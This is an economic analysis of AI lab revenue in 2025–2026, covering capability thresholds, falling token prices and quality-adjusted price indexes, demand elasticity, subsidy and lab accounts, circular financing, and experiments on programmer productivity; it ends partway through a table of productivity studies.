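*State of AI* found that most new users of a model soon drifted away, but a few groups stayed. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, and the same was true of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. According to the report, these models were the first to do certain jobs well enough, so customers built their systems around them and had little reason to switch. It found no such group for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose share of use was negligible by the end of 2025. These findings give some support to the idea that customers commit to a model when it crosses a capability threshold, but they may also have stayed because switching was inconvenient.

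Revenue could grow smoothly even if this theory is right, because many small jumps at different times would add up to a smooth total. A jump would be visible only if a large group of customers reached their minimum together, as programmers may have done after Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's constant-growth curves explained 98 to 99 percent of the variation in each lab's revenue after it passed $1 billion, but almost any series that keeps multiplying fits such a curve well. Anthropic's revenue did so despite the possible slowdown in July 2025.

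The autumn of 2026 also gives a rough test of the alternative view, that revenue rises smoothly with capability. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 161 in August to 166 with GPT-6 Astra. Under the AI Futures Project's formula, that rise should have taken the leading lab's revenue from $65 billion to about $140 billion, or to about $118 billion under the forecasters' more cautious assumption of roughly sixfold growth. Actual revenue was $81 billion by the end of October. Buyers may need more time, but if sales depend on thresholds, the missing revenue may not arrive until models become dependable enough for another large group of customers.

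## What falling prices do to revenue

Revenue can also fall behind capability because AI gets cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 15 percent as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who switched from Astra to Sol would have to give it almost seven times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same amount. If customers increase their use by less than that, revenue falls, even though the models have improved and people use them more.

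### Three prices for the same work

Labs publish a price per token. The price of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. The capability-adjusted price is the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a science test.

In the hypothetical example below, a customer can replace an old model with a more capable one, or with a cheaper one that is only as capable as the old one.

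| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Price per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $10.00 | 20,000 | 50% | $0.40 |
| More capable | $5.00 | 200,000 | 90% | $1.11 |
| Cheap | $0.50 | 20,000 | 50% | $0.02 |

A customer who moves from the old model to the more capable one pays half as much per token but nearly three times as much per completed task. Meanwhile, the price of the old model's level of performance has fallen by 95%.

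Reasoning models use more tokens because they write out long working before they answer, and customers pay for that text. Agents use more still, because at each step they read the whole conversation again. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 5,000 tokens:

tokens read = 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25,250,000

The finished conversation is only 500,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 25 million.

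The particle physics paper *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports the token use and cost of a real project. Over 3,708 messages, Fable 5.1 processed 1.46 billion tokens, of which it wrote only 3.7 million. This cost $1,038 at list prices, or 71 cents per million tokens, although Fable 5.1 nominally costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The average was lower because labs charge much less when a model rereads recent text, and rereading made up 97 percent of the project's input. Without that discount, the whole project, which also used other models, would have cost about $100,000 at list prices instead of $18,000.

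At the frontier, growing token use has outweighed falling token prices. *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found that the cost of running the best available model on three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A customer who always wants the best model therefore pays more each year, even though matching last year's performance costs much less.

Buyers seem to take into account that reasoning models need more tokens for a given task. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly use of models on OpenRouter. Among models with the same capability, token price and other measured features, reasoning models attracted about a seventh as much use as other models. They attribute this gap to the extra tokens.

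A model with expensive tokens can still cost less per task if it uses few of them. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argued in July that work cost the least with the most expensive tokens. This did not hold in Artificial Analysis's mid-November tests, where a task cost more than six times as much with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

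The best-known estimates of how fast prices fall come from Epoch AI, which in 2025 tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six tests. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost 12 cents. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold per year. Across all the scores it tracked, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

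These are prices per token, so they miss the growth in tokens per task. Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied each model's token price by the tokens it used to complete a whole test. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then fitted this equation:

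log(price of running the test) = constant + b × performance + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast the price changes when performance stays the same. On the science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5), and on competition mathematics it fell 11.7-fold (5 to 26). On a software engineering test it fell 4.7-fold, but this estimate comes from only 13 observations and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

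Gundlach and colleagues also credit better algorithms with cutting prices about threefold a year. They estimated this from open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Prices of these models should stay close to the cost of running them, because any company can host them. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models scoring in the highest range on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

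Two other estimates are higher. A LessWrong forum post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on two coding tests halves about every two months, or about 64-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), another Epoch AI report, looks for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, including by using different reasoning settings. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives that report's estimate as a fall of about 13-fold a year since 2023.

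### Adjusting a price index for quality

All these studies track the price of the cheapest model that can do the job, but most customers use other models. To estimate an average price for the whole market, statisticians usually start with a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each product from month to month. This works badly for AI because most improvements come in new products. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026 at the same base price as its predecessor, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers got a better model for the same money, but a matched-model index would record no change in price.

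A hedonic index tries to correct this by estimating how price depends on quality:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and the month effects measure how prices change over time at a fixed capability. Economists have long used this method for computer prices, with features such as clock speed and memory in place of capability.

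Zhu applied both methods to 21,024 list prices, estimating capability from 4,605 test scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7 percent a year and the hedonic index about 40 percent (95 percent interval 10 to 59). The average list price rose, so the whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models at similar prices. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

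List prices have levelled off only recently. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models.

Zhang and colleagues calculated a hedonic price index for OpenRouter that gives heavily used models more weight. It fell 71 percent a year from February 2024 to October 2026. A usage-weighted matched-model index based on the same data rose 11 percent a year because the prices of two popular models increased from their promotional launch levels.

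| Estimate | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, cheapest model at a given score | 2023 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Coding task at a given score | From June 2023 | 64-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5- to 10-fold |
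| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens at a given capability, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The average price customers pay has fallen more slowly than even the slowest of these declines. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell only 17 percent a year, because buyers spent much of the saving on better models. A forecaster would therefore be badly wrong to assume that a 40-fold fall in the price of GPT-4's performance cut revenue 40-fold.

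### From price to revenue

How revenue responds to a price cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant e, then:

use = A × price^(−e)

revenue = price × use = A × price^(1 − e)

A stands for everything else that affects demand, including the number of customers and what the models can do. If A stays the same and the price falls to a tenth, revenue is multiplied by 0.1^(1 − e), which equals 10^(e − 1):

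| Elasticity | Use multiplied by | Revenue multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 |

Use grows in every row, so a rise in tokens doesn't show that the extra use made up for a price cut. *State of AI* found some evidence of the Jevons paradox, with very cheap, fast models leading people to use AI for far more tasks and consume more tokens in total. But total token use would also rise at an elasticity of 0.7, and revenue would halve.

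Improving models also change A. OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. If the 17 percent yearly fall in the average price had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 19, which is hard to believe. New customers, better models and agents must explain most of it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing models while holding capability, speed and several other features fixed. They found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model, meaning that a tenfold price cut would halve its revenue. They also looked for a natural experiment in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model at about a tenth of the incumbents' prices, but the incumbents barely changed theirs, so there was almost no price change to study.

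The economists warn that their data may miss some advantages of expensive models, which would make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity below one is also odd for a profit-maximising company, which could raise its price, earn more revenue and serve fewer tokens. Tracking individual models through their own price changes gave an even lower estimate, 0.36, with a standard error of 0.22.

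The estimate also describes one model competing with others. A lab that cuts its price alone takes some of its new business from rivals. That can't happen when every lab cuts prices together, so total use probably grows less. *State of AI* likewise judged overall demand to be inelastic, with businesses paying high prices for important work while hobbyists moved to cheap models. No estimate here covers the labs' total revenue, so it is unclear whether their price cuts have raised or lowered it.

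In its best-known price cut, Anthropic charged 67 percent less for Opus 4.5 than for its predecessor, according to YipitData, so a customer had to use three times as many tokens to spend as much as before. Anthropic's revenue then surged, but the new model was also more capable. The surge is therefore weak evidence that demand is highly sensitive to price, and weaker evidence than it first appears that better capability raises revenue.

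### What Anthropic's $600 million measures

Lower prices reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the passage of its amended filing that Nolan quotes. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so lower prices offset about a tenth of the growth from higher usage.

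The figure combines lower list prices on new models with discounts negotiated with particular customers. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have earned at its old prices, because a split of this kind normally counts the use that lower prices attract as part of higher usage. Once that extra use is included, the cuts would have reduced Anthropic's revenue by only about $180 million if the price elasticity of demand were 0.7, and raised it by about $290 million if it were 1.5.

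Customers can also pay less by switching to a cheaper model, and a list of price cuts would probably leave out those savings. The average price that businesses on Ramp paid for an Anthropic token fell 22 percent in late summer 2026, while the price cuts in the filing amount to a little over 3 percent of quarterly revenue. Some of the gap probably comes from switching, though the two figures cover different periods and customers.

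### Rivals, open weights and price rises

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI, citing efficiency gains, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80 percent and that of the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. To bring in the same revenue as before, Luna's customers would have to use five times as many tokens, and Terra's 25 percent more. Anthropic then scrapped a plan to raise Sonnet 5's price from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. Anthropic gave no reason, but the episode shows that competition can hold down a lab's revenue even when its own prices don't fall.

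Price cuts on existing models are rare. On OpenRouter, list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues observed. Competition mostly works by making older models obsolete. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the share it lost. A lab that stops releasing better models can therefore lose sales quickly even if it never changes its prices.

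Cheap open-weight models also threaten the labs' revenue. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost six times as much on average. At those prices, closed models would receive about 96 percent of the spending. If all their customers switched to open models and kept using the same number of tokens, total spending would fall by 80 percent. OpenRouter has just under 1 percent of the market, and its users can switch more easily than most, so this is only an illustration of what the labs could lose. YipitData found that the average token price on OpenRouter fell about 15 percent in the first three months of 2026 as developers moved to cheaper models.

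Labs have also found ways to charge more. Anthropic used to sell large companies a flat subscription at $40 or $200 per user per month. Under the new plan, described in Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, a company pays $10 for each nontechnical user and $20 for each user of Claude Code, plus a charge for every token. A programmer who uses $500 worth of tokens a month used to cost the company $200 and now costs $520. An employee who hardly uses Claude costs less than before.

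Anthropic introduced the change in November 2025, a spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Anthropic Is Jacking Up the Price for Power Users*, 2026), and by February it applied to all new enterprise customers. The new billing would have raised revenue from heavy users even if the model and their use of it had stayed the same, so it may account for some of the revenue surge that followed Opus 4.5.

More expensive models can raise the average price per token. Fable 5.1's output tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.6's did. A lab can cut the price of a given capability and still earn more per token if enough customers move to its new top model.

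### Output adjusted for quality

Economists can remove the effect of price by dividing revenue growth by the change in a price index:

growth in output = growth in revenue / change in price index

Dividing revenue by a hedonic price index gives an estimate of output adjusted for quality, in which a million tokens from a better model count as more output than a million from a worse one. If revenue stays the same for a year while the quality-adjusted price falls by half, the lab's output by this measure has doubled.

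Adjusting revenue for falling prices gives very different results depending on the price index. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. The table applies several estimates of the yearly fall in prices to that figure. The periods of these estimates don't match exactly, and they describe the whole market rather than Anthropic alone, so the results show only how wide the range is.

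| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in Anthropic's output |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model (Zhu) | 7% | 13-fold |
| Hedonic, unweighted (Zhu) | 40% | 20-fold |
| Hedonic, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 42-fold |
| Cheapest models at a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80–90% | 61- to 123-fold |

Adjusting for prices could also change how we interpret OpenAI's autumn, when revenue was flat for two months. If its prices fell at the 71 percent yearly rate, its output grew by 23 percent over those two months. If its prices didn't fall at all, as in Zhu's index for early 2026, its output was flat too.

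Official statistics are unlikely to settle this soon, because the US consumer price index would miss most of the gain from new AI models. As Zhu notes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a matched-model method for software in the index, without hedonic adjustment.

A hedonic index also has serious weaknesses, starting with the capability scale. Zhu found signs that six of the ten tests linking older models to newer ones may have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between them. Under one treatment of measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 59 percent to 32 percent. Researchers who rank the models identically can therefore still disagree about how fast output is growing.

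Zhu's index also uses list prices, so it misses any change in discounts, which may have grown or shrunk. It covers only text and code sold by the token, which leaves out chatbot subscriptions. Most importantly, it measures the price per token, and better models may use more tokens per task. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, partly because all the token counts came from the summer of 2026.

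Even a perfect index would measure the capability supplied, not its value to a particular buyer. A translation agency that is happy with its current model gains little from a new one that is better at mathematics, but the index would count the improvement as extra output.

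## How much use is subsidised, and by whom

A lab can afford to cut a price if its costs have fallen, or if somebody else pays part of the cost. People who call AI "subsidised" mean that somebody else pays, but they may be making any of four different claims:

| Claim | Who pays the difference | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A lab charges less for a request than the computing costs | Investors, or buyers of the lab's other products | The price and the computing cost of the same request |
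| Heavy subscribers cost more than their flat fee | Light subscribers on the same plan | How much each subscriber uses, and what that use costs |
| Free users cost money to serve | Paying users, advertisers or investors | The cost of serving free users, and the advertising income they bring in |
| Sales cover serving but not training | Investors | Accounts that separate serving from training |

A lab can profit from every request and still lose billions of dollars, because training the next model costs more than the lab earns from serving the current one. Likewise, a subscription plan can make money overall even if its busiest users cost more than they pay.

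### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra. Salaries, marketing and other costs brought its operating expenses to $17.5 billion, so it made an operating loss of $567 million.

Subtracting the computing bill leaves $7.1 billion, or 42 percent of revenue. This differs from a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers, because the computing bill includes training and research, which aren't costs of supplying customers, and excludes some costs that are, such as cloud providers' cut.

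The accounts do put a limit on the cost of the computing used to serve customers. The table shows how much revenue would be left after paying that cost if it made up different shares of total computing spending. The lowest share, 40 percent, is what Epoch AI assumed when estimating OpenAI's costs.

| Share of computing used to serve customers | Serving cost | Revenue left over |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3.9 billion | 77% |
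| 70% | $6.9 billion | 59% |
| 100% | $9.9 billion | 42% |

Anthropic's sales would easily have covered its spending on computing even if all that computing had gone to serving customers. This assumes that the spending includes all the computing behind Claude, even when a cloud provider makes the sale. The providers' cut, perhaps 6 to 10 percent of revenue, is too small to change the result. Anthropic therefore doesn't sell its average request at a loss, though it may lose money on particular products or customers.

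Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's computing costs for 2023 at $433 million, more than ten times that year's revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, the company spent $4.4 billion on computing, against sales of $2.5 billion. In the same months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion, against sales of $33.2 billion.

The third quarter was less profitable than the second. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion. In the filing, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity on long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

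Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its preferred measure, adjusted operating profit, also excludes pay in shares and comes to about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. But paying staff in shares is still a cost to existing shareholders, because it reduces their stake in the company.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. The notes rose in value as the company did. The net loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether customers paid enough for their tokens.

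Investors have so far covered only a small part of Anthropic's costs in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion. Its sales from the start of 2023 to September 2026 totalled $38 billion. The company therefore used about 26 cents of investors' money for every dollar that customers paid.

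### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI's figures all come from leaks, though its accounts for 2025 had been audited. They first appeared in Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a critic of the AI industry and sells a paid newsletter, but the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion, more than the company's total revenue, so investors paid for most of it.

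Serving customers looks like much less of a problem, because OpenAI's sales covered the cost on two different sets of figures. OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sold, was $7.5 billion, according to TechSpot. That leaves a gross margin of 43 percent, up from 28 percent in 2024. Sacra gives a lower margin of 33 percent and puts the cost of running the models at $8.4 billion. That is more than the entire cost of revenue in the accounts, so either Sacra's estimate is too high or OpenAI books some of its serving costs under another heading.

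OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives an earlier forecast of $25 billion to $27 billion. If OpenAI's fourth-quarter sales match its run rate of $50 billion a year, its 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion. Investors would then supply about $1.30 for every dollar from customers. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover $45 billion a year for nearly three years.

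### Who pays for free users

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, estimates that serving OpenAI's 910 million non-paying users costs about $2.9 billion. If that is a yearly figure, each of them costs about $3.20 a year.

Revenue from paying users could have covered the cost of serving free users in 2025. Subtracting that $2.9 billion cost from Sacra's estimate of $8.4 billion for serving all users leaves $5.5 billion for serving those who paid. Their $13.1 billion was therefore enough to cover both groups, with about $4.7 billion left for research and everything else. Subscription revenue and investors' money go into the same account, so it is impossible to trace which covered a particular free user's costs.

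Advertisers may soon cover the whole cost of serving OpenAI's free users. Sacra put OpenAI's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year in August 2026, and the Korean account of the Wall Street Journal's report later put it at $3 billion. The higher figure would match PitchBook's estimate of the cost, though the cost has probably risen since PitchBook made that estimate.

Free use may still raise future revenue if free users later subscribe, in much the same way as marketing would.

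### Who says serving is profitable

Benedict Evans (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, considers it clear that serving has positive gross margins, but he gives no figures. According to Galileo Research (2026), an anonymous investment site, SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's margin on serving rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent while its run rate grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. A margin of 70 percent would fit the third-quarter accounts if serving used about half of Anthropic's computing.

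SemiAnalysis, which sells such estimates to investors, seems to have been too optimistic about Anthropic's third quarter. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit of more than $1 billion, but Anthropic then reported an operating loss. The forecast holds only if "profit" excludes the donation charges.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* calls AI use "still partially subsidized" and predicts that investors will not put up with this for long. It gives no cost figures. Forrester sells advice to companies that buy AI, and it uses the prediction to warn them against long contracts and offer them a consultation.

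Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, was more scathing about Anthropic's finances. He argued in late September that the company fed journalists stories of profit based on accounting methods it wouldn't define, and that it would never make the claim in writing. Anthropic did so a month later, when its filing reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. But Gruber was right to distrust undefined measures, since the company made an operating loss over the first nine months as a whole.

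The two sides are partly talking about different things. The accounts support Evans on the average sale, but Forrester's claim, qualified by "partially", could still hold if a minority of sales are below cost. It is most plausible for flat-rate plans. The price of open-weight models should stay close to the cost of running them, so a lab that charged much less for metered use of a model of similar size would probably be selling below cost.

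### A flat-rate plan, worked through

Anthropic's most expensive plan for individuals, a version of Max, costs $200 a month. The particle physics project, an example of heavy use, used Fable 5.1 tokens with a list price of $1,038. If the plan's limits allowed that much use in a month, a subscriber would get the same tokens for $200.

Critics of flat-rate plans sometimes treat the $800 difference as the lab's loss. But the list price includes the lab's profit, so the loss depends on what the tokens cost to serve. Anthropic doesn't publish that. SemiAnalysis's margin of 70 percent implies about 30 cents for each dollar of sales, and the third-quarter accounts imply at most 58 cents. Both are averages for the whole company, and since many customers pay less than the list price, the cost per dollar of list price is probably lower. The light subscriber's use in this table is invented:

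| | Heavy subscriber | Light subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $200 | $200 |
| List price of tokens used | $1,000 | $100 |
| Serving cost at 30 cents per dollar | $300 | $30 |
| Lab's gain or loss | −$100 | $170 |
| Serving cost at 58 cents per dollar | $580 | $58 |
| Lab's gain or loss | −$380 | $142 |

The lab loses between $100 and $380 a month on each heavy subscriber. If a fifth of subscribers are heavy users, the lab still makes $11,600 a month from every 100 subscribers at the lower cost, or $3,760 at the higher one. The plan loses money only if heavy users make up more than 63 percent of subscribers at the lower cost, or 27 percent at the higher one.

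Labs can also limit the loss by capping use. Evans compares this to mobile phone networks, which handled a 1,500-fold rise in data traffic partly by selling flat-rate bundles with caps. Anthropic's plans have usage limits, and Forrester reports that recent limits frustrated many customers.

Flat-rate plans distort usage figures more than revenue figures. A subscriber who has paid $200 can give Claude a task worth only a few cents to her, since it costs her nothing extra. The number of tokens she uses is therefore poor evidence of what AI is worth, but she still chose to spend the $200. Subscriptions also bring in only 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

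### Metering and large bills

Besides moving large companies from flat fees to metered billing, Anthropic now offers smaller companies a similar plan they can buy without negotiating. Sacra lists the price as $20 per user per month, billed annually with a minimum of 20 users, plus all usage at the rates developers pay. Anthropic also charges 8 cents an hour, on top of token charges, to run an agent on its systems.

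Revenue is better evidence of what customers will pay when use is metered than when they pay a flat fee, because each extra task adds to the bill. A manager who sees that a report cost $40 can decide whether the next one is worth it.

Many companies were unhappy with their AI bills. In early June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were beginning to realise how much they spent on Claude.

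An AI consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Axios names neither the consultant nor the client, and the amount is hard to believe because it would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly sales in the second quarter. If the story is true, the client spent that money because it didn't monitor its metered usage, not because it judged the work worth the money.

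Other customers responded by spending more. Evans reports that Salesforce raised its AI budget tenfold while Uber was struggling to stay within its own. He suggests that Uber overspent because it would have set its 2026 budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well.

Despite the complaints, Anthropic's sales kept growing in the third quarter, though much more slowly than before. Customers outside the top five supplied 79 percent of that quarter's revenue, so it didn't depend on a few large accounts. Better models and new customers also raised sales, so we can't tell from these figures how a particular company responded to its first metered bill.

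### Circular financing

Some investors who cover the labs' losses are also their suppliers. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a lab, and the lab spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics worry that this creates artificial sales, most of which count as the suppliers' revenue rather than the labs'.

If a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money renting computing from that company, the cloud company books $10 billion of revenue. The lab books none from the deal, because selling shares isn't a sale to a customer. The lab's revenue rises only if it uses the computing to make something customers buy.

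| Flow of money | Lab's revenue | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares in the lab | No | No |
| Lab rents computing or buys chips from the supplier | No | Yes |
| Supplier pays for the lab's models for its own staff | Yes | No |
| Supplier resells the lab's models to its customers | Yes, in full or only the lab's share | Yes, in full or only the supplier's cut |
| Supplier funds a start-up that buys the lab's models | Yes | No |

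OpenAI's leaked accounts show that in 2025 it paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, which was more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million, and SoftBank, another large investor, paid it $867 million. If all the money from these two investors counted as sales, it made up 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with cloud computing, resells Claude and competes with it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, which will add to Google's revenue and not to Anthropic's. Anthropic does book a sale when a Google Cloud customer pays for Claude, but that money comes from the customer rather than from Google.

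The last flow in the table is the hardest to measure, because a start-up that spends its investors' money on Claude looks like any other customer in Anthropic's accounts. If the start-up's product never earns enough to cover the bill, Anthropic will lose that revenue when the funding runs out.

These arrangements are common in the industry. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,246 AI firms for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They call an investment circular if the investor and the recipient also traded with each other at any time between 2021 and 2025. By value, 55 percent of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, and 46 percent of that investment was circular, so circular investment made up about a quarter of all investment in AI firms.

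That figure is probably too high, because the economists counted the full value of a funding round as circular if any of its investors traded with the company. In most cases the investor was the company's supplier, as in the cloud example.

Suppliers can have good reasons to invest in AI labs. A cloud company sees how much computing a lab uses and how fast its needs are growing, which an outside lender can't easily observe, so it may be the first to recognise that a young customer is worth funding. The investment can still help keep AI prices low, because a lab with plenty of supplier money can go longer before its sales cover its costs.

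The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

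The warning is about financial stability, not about whether the labs' existing sales are real. But it does describe how a sales shortfall could grow. If a lab had a disappointing year, its suppliers might invest less, and the lab might then have to raise prices or buy less computing. Either could reduce its sales further.

### How far subsidy weakens the evidence

A customer who knowingly pays $100 for AI thinks it is worth at least $100, even if investors cover some of the lab's costs. But the subsidy makes revenue weaker evidence that customers would pay enough to keep the lab in business without investors' help.

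Labs would probably keep most of their revenue if they had to cover only the cost of serving their models. At both labs, customers as a group already pay more than that. The revenue most at risk comes from heavy users on flat-rate plans and from start-ups that rely on investors' money to pay their AI bills.

Training costs make a much bigger difference, especially for OpenAI. If use and costs had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to raise its prices by about 3 percent to break even in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI by 160 percent to break even in 2025. Anthropic's revenue is therefore fairly good evidence that customers will pay for nearly everything the company does, while OpenAI's is good evidence only that they will pay for the models it has already trained.

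Anthropic's position also depends on continued growth. It has committed to pay $69.8 billion, mostly for computing, in the twelve months from October 2026, equal to 86 percent of its October run rate. If its sales stopped growing, it would have little left for staff and other bills, and investors would have to cover much more of the cost of each customer's use.

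## Whether buyers become more productive

If customers pay for AI because it helps them work, their output should rise. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about twelve times what they were a year earlier. Over the same year, US output per hour worked rose by a little over 2 percent, about its usual rate. Researchers have found that AI's effect is smaller and harder to see in whole firms than in single tasks, and smaller and harder to see still in national statistics.

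### Experiments on single tasks

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign access to AI, many of which study programmers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two early studies of GitHub Copilot. Peng and colleagues had freelancers write a web server, and those with Copilot were 55.8 percent more productive. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

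Results from one assigned task may not carry over to ordinary work. Access to Copilot raised the number of code changes that developers submitted each week by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft, but by only 8 or 9 percent at Accenture. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes another experiment with an average speed-up of 21 percent, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for developers' skill and familiarity with the task.

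The best-known negative result comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 16 developers working on mature projects that they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

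That trial used tools from the first half of 2025, before coding agents worked well. METR (2026) began a larger one that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and this time AI seemed to save time:

| Experiment | Participants | AI tools | Measure | Effect of AI (95% interval for METR's trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | GitHub Copilot | Productivity on one set task | 55.8% higher |
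| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | GitHub Copilot | Tasks completed | 26% more |
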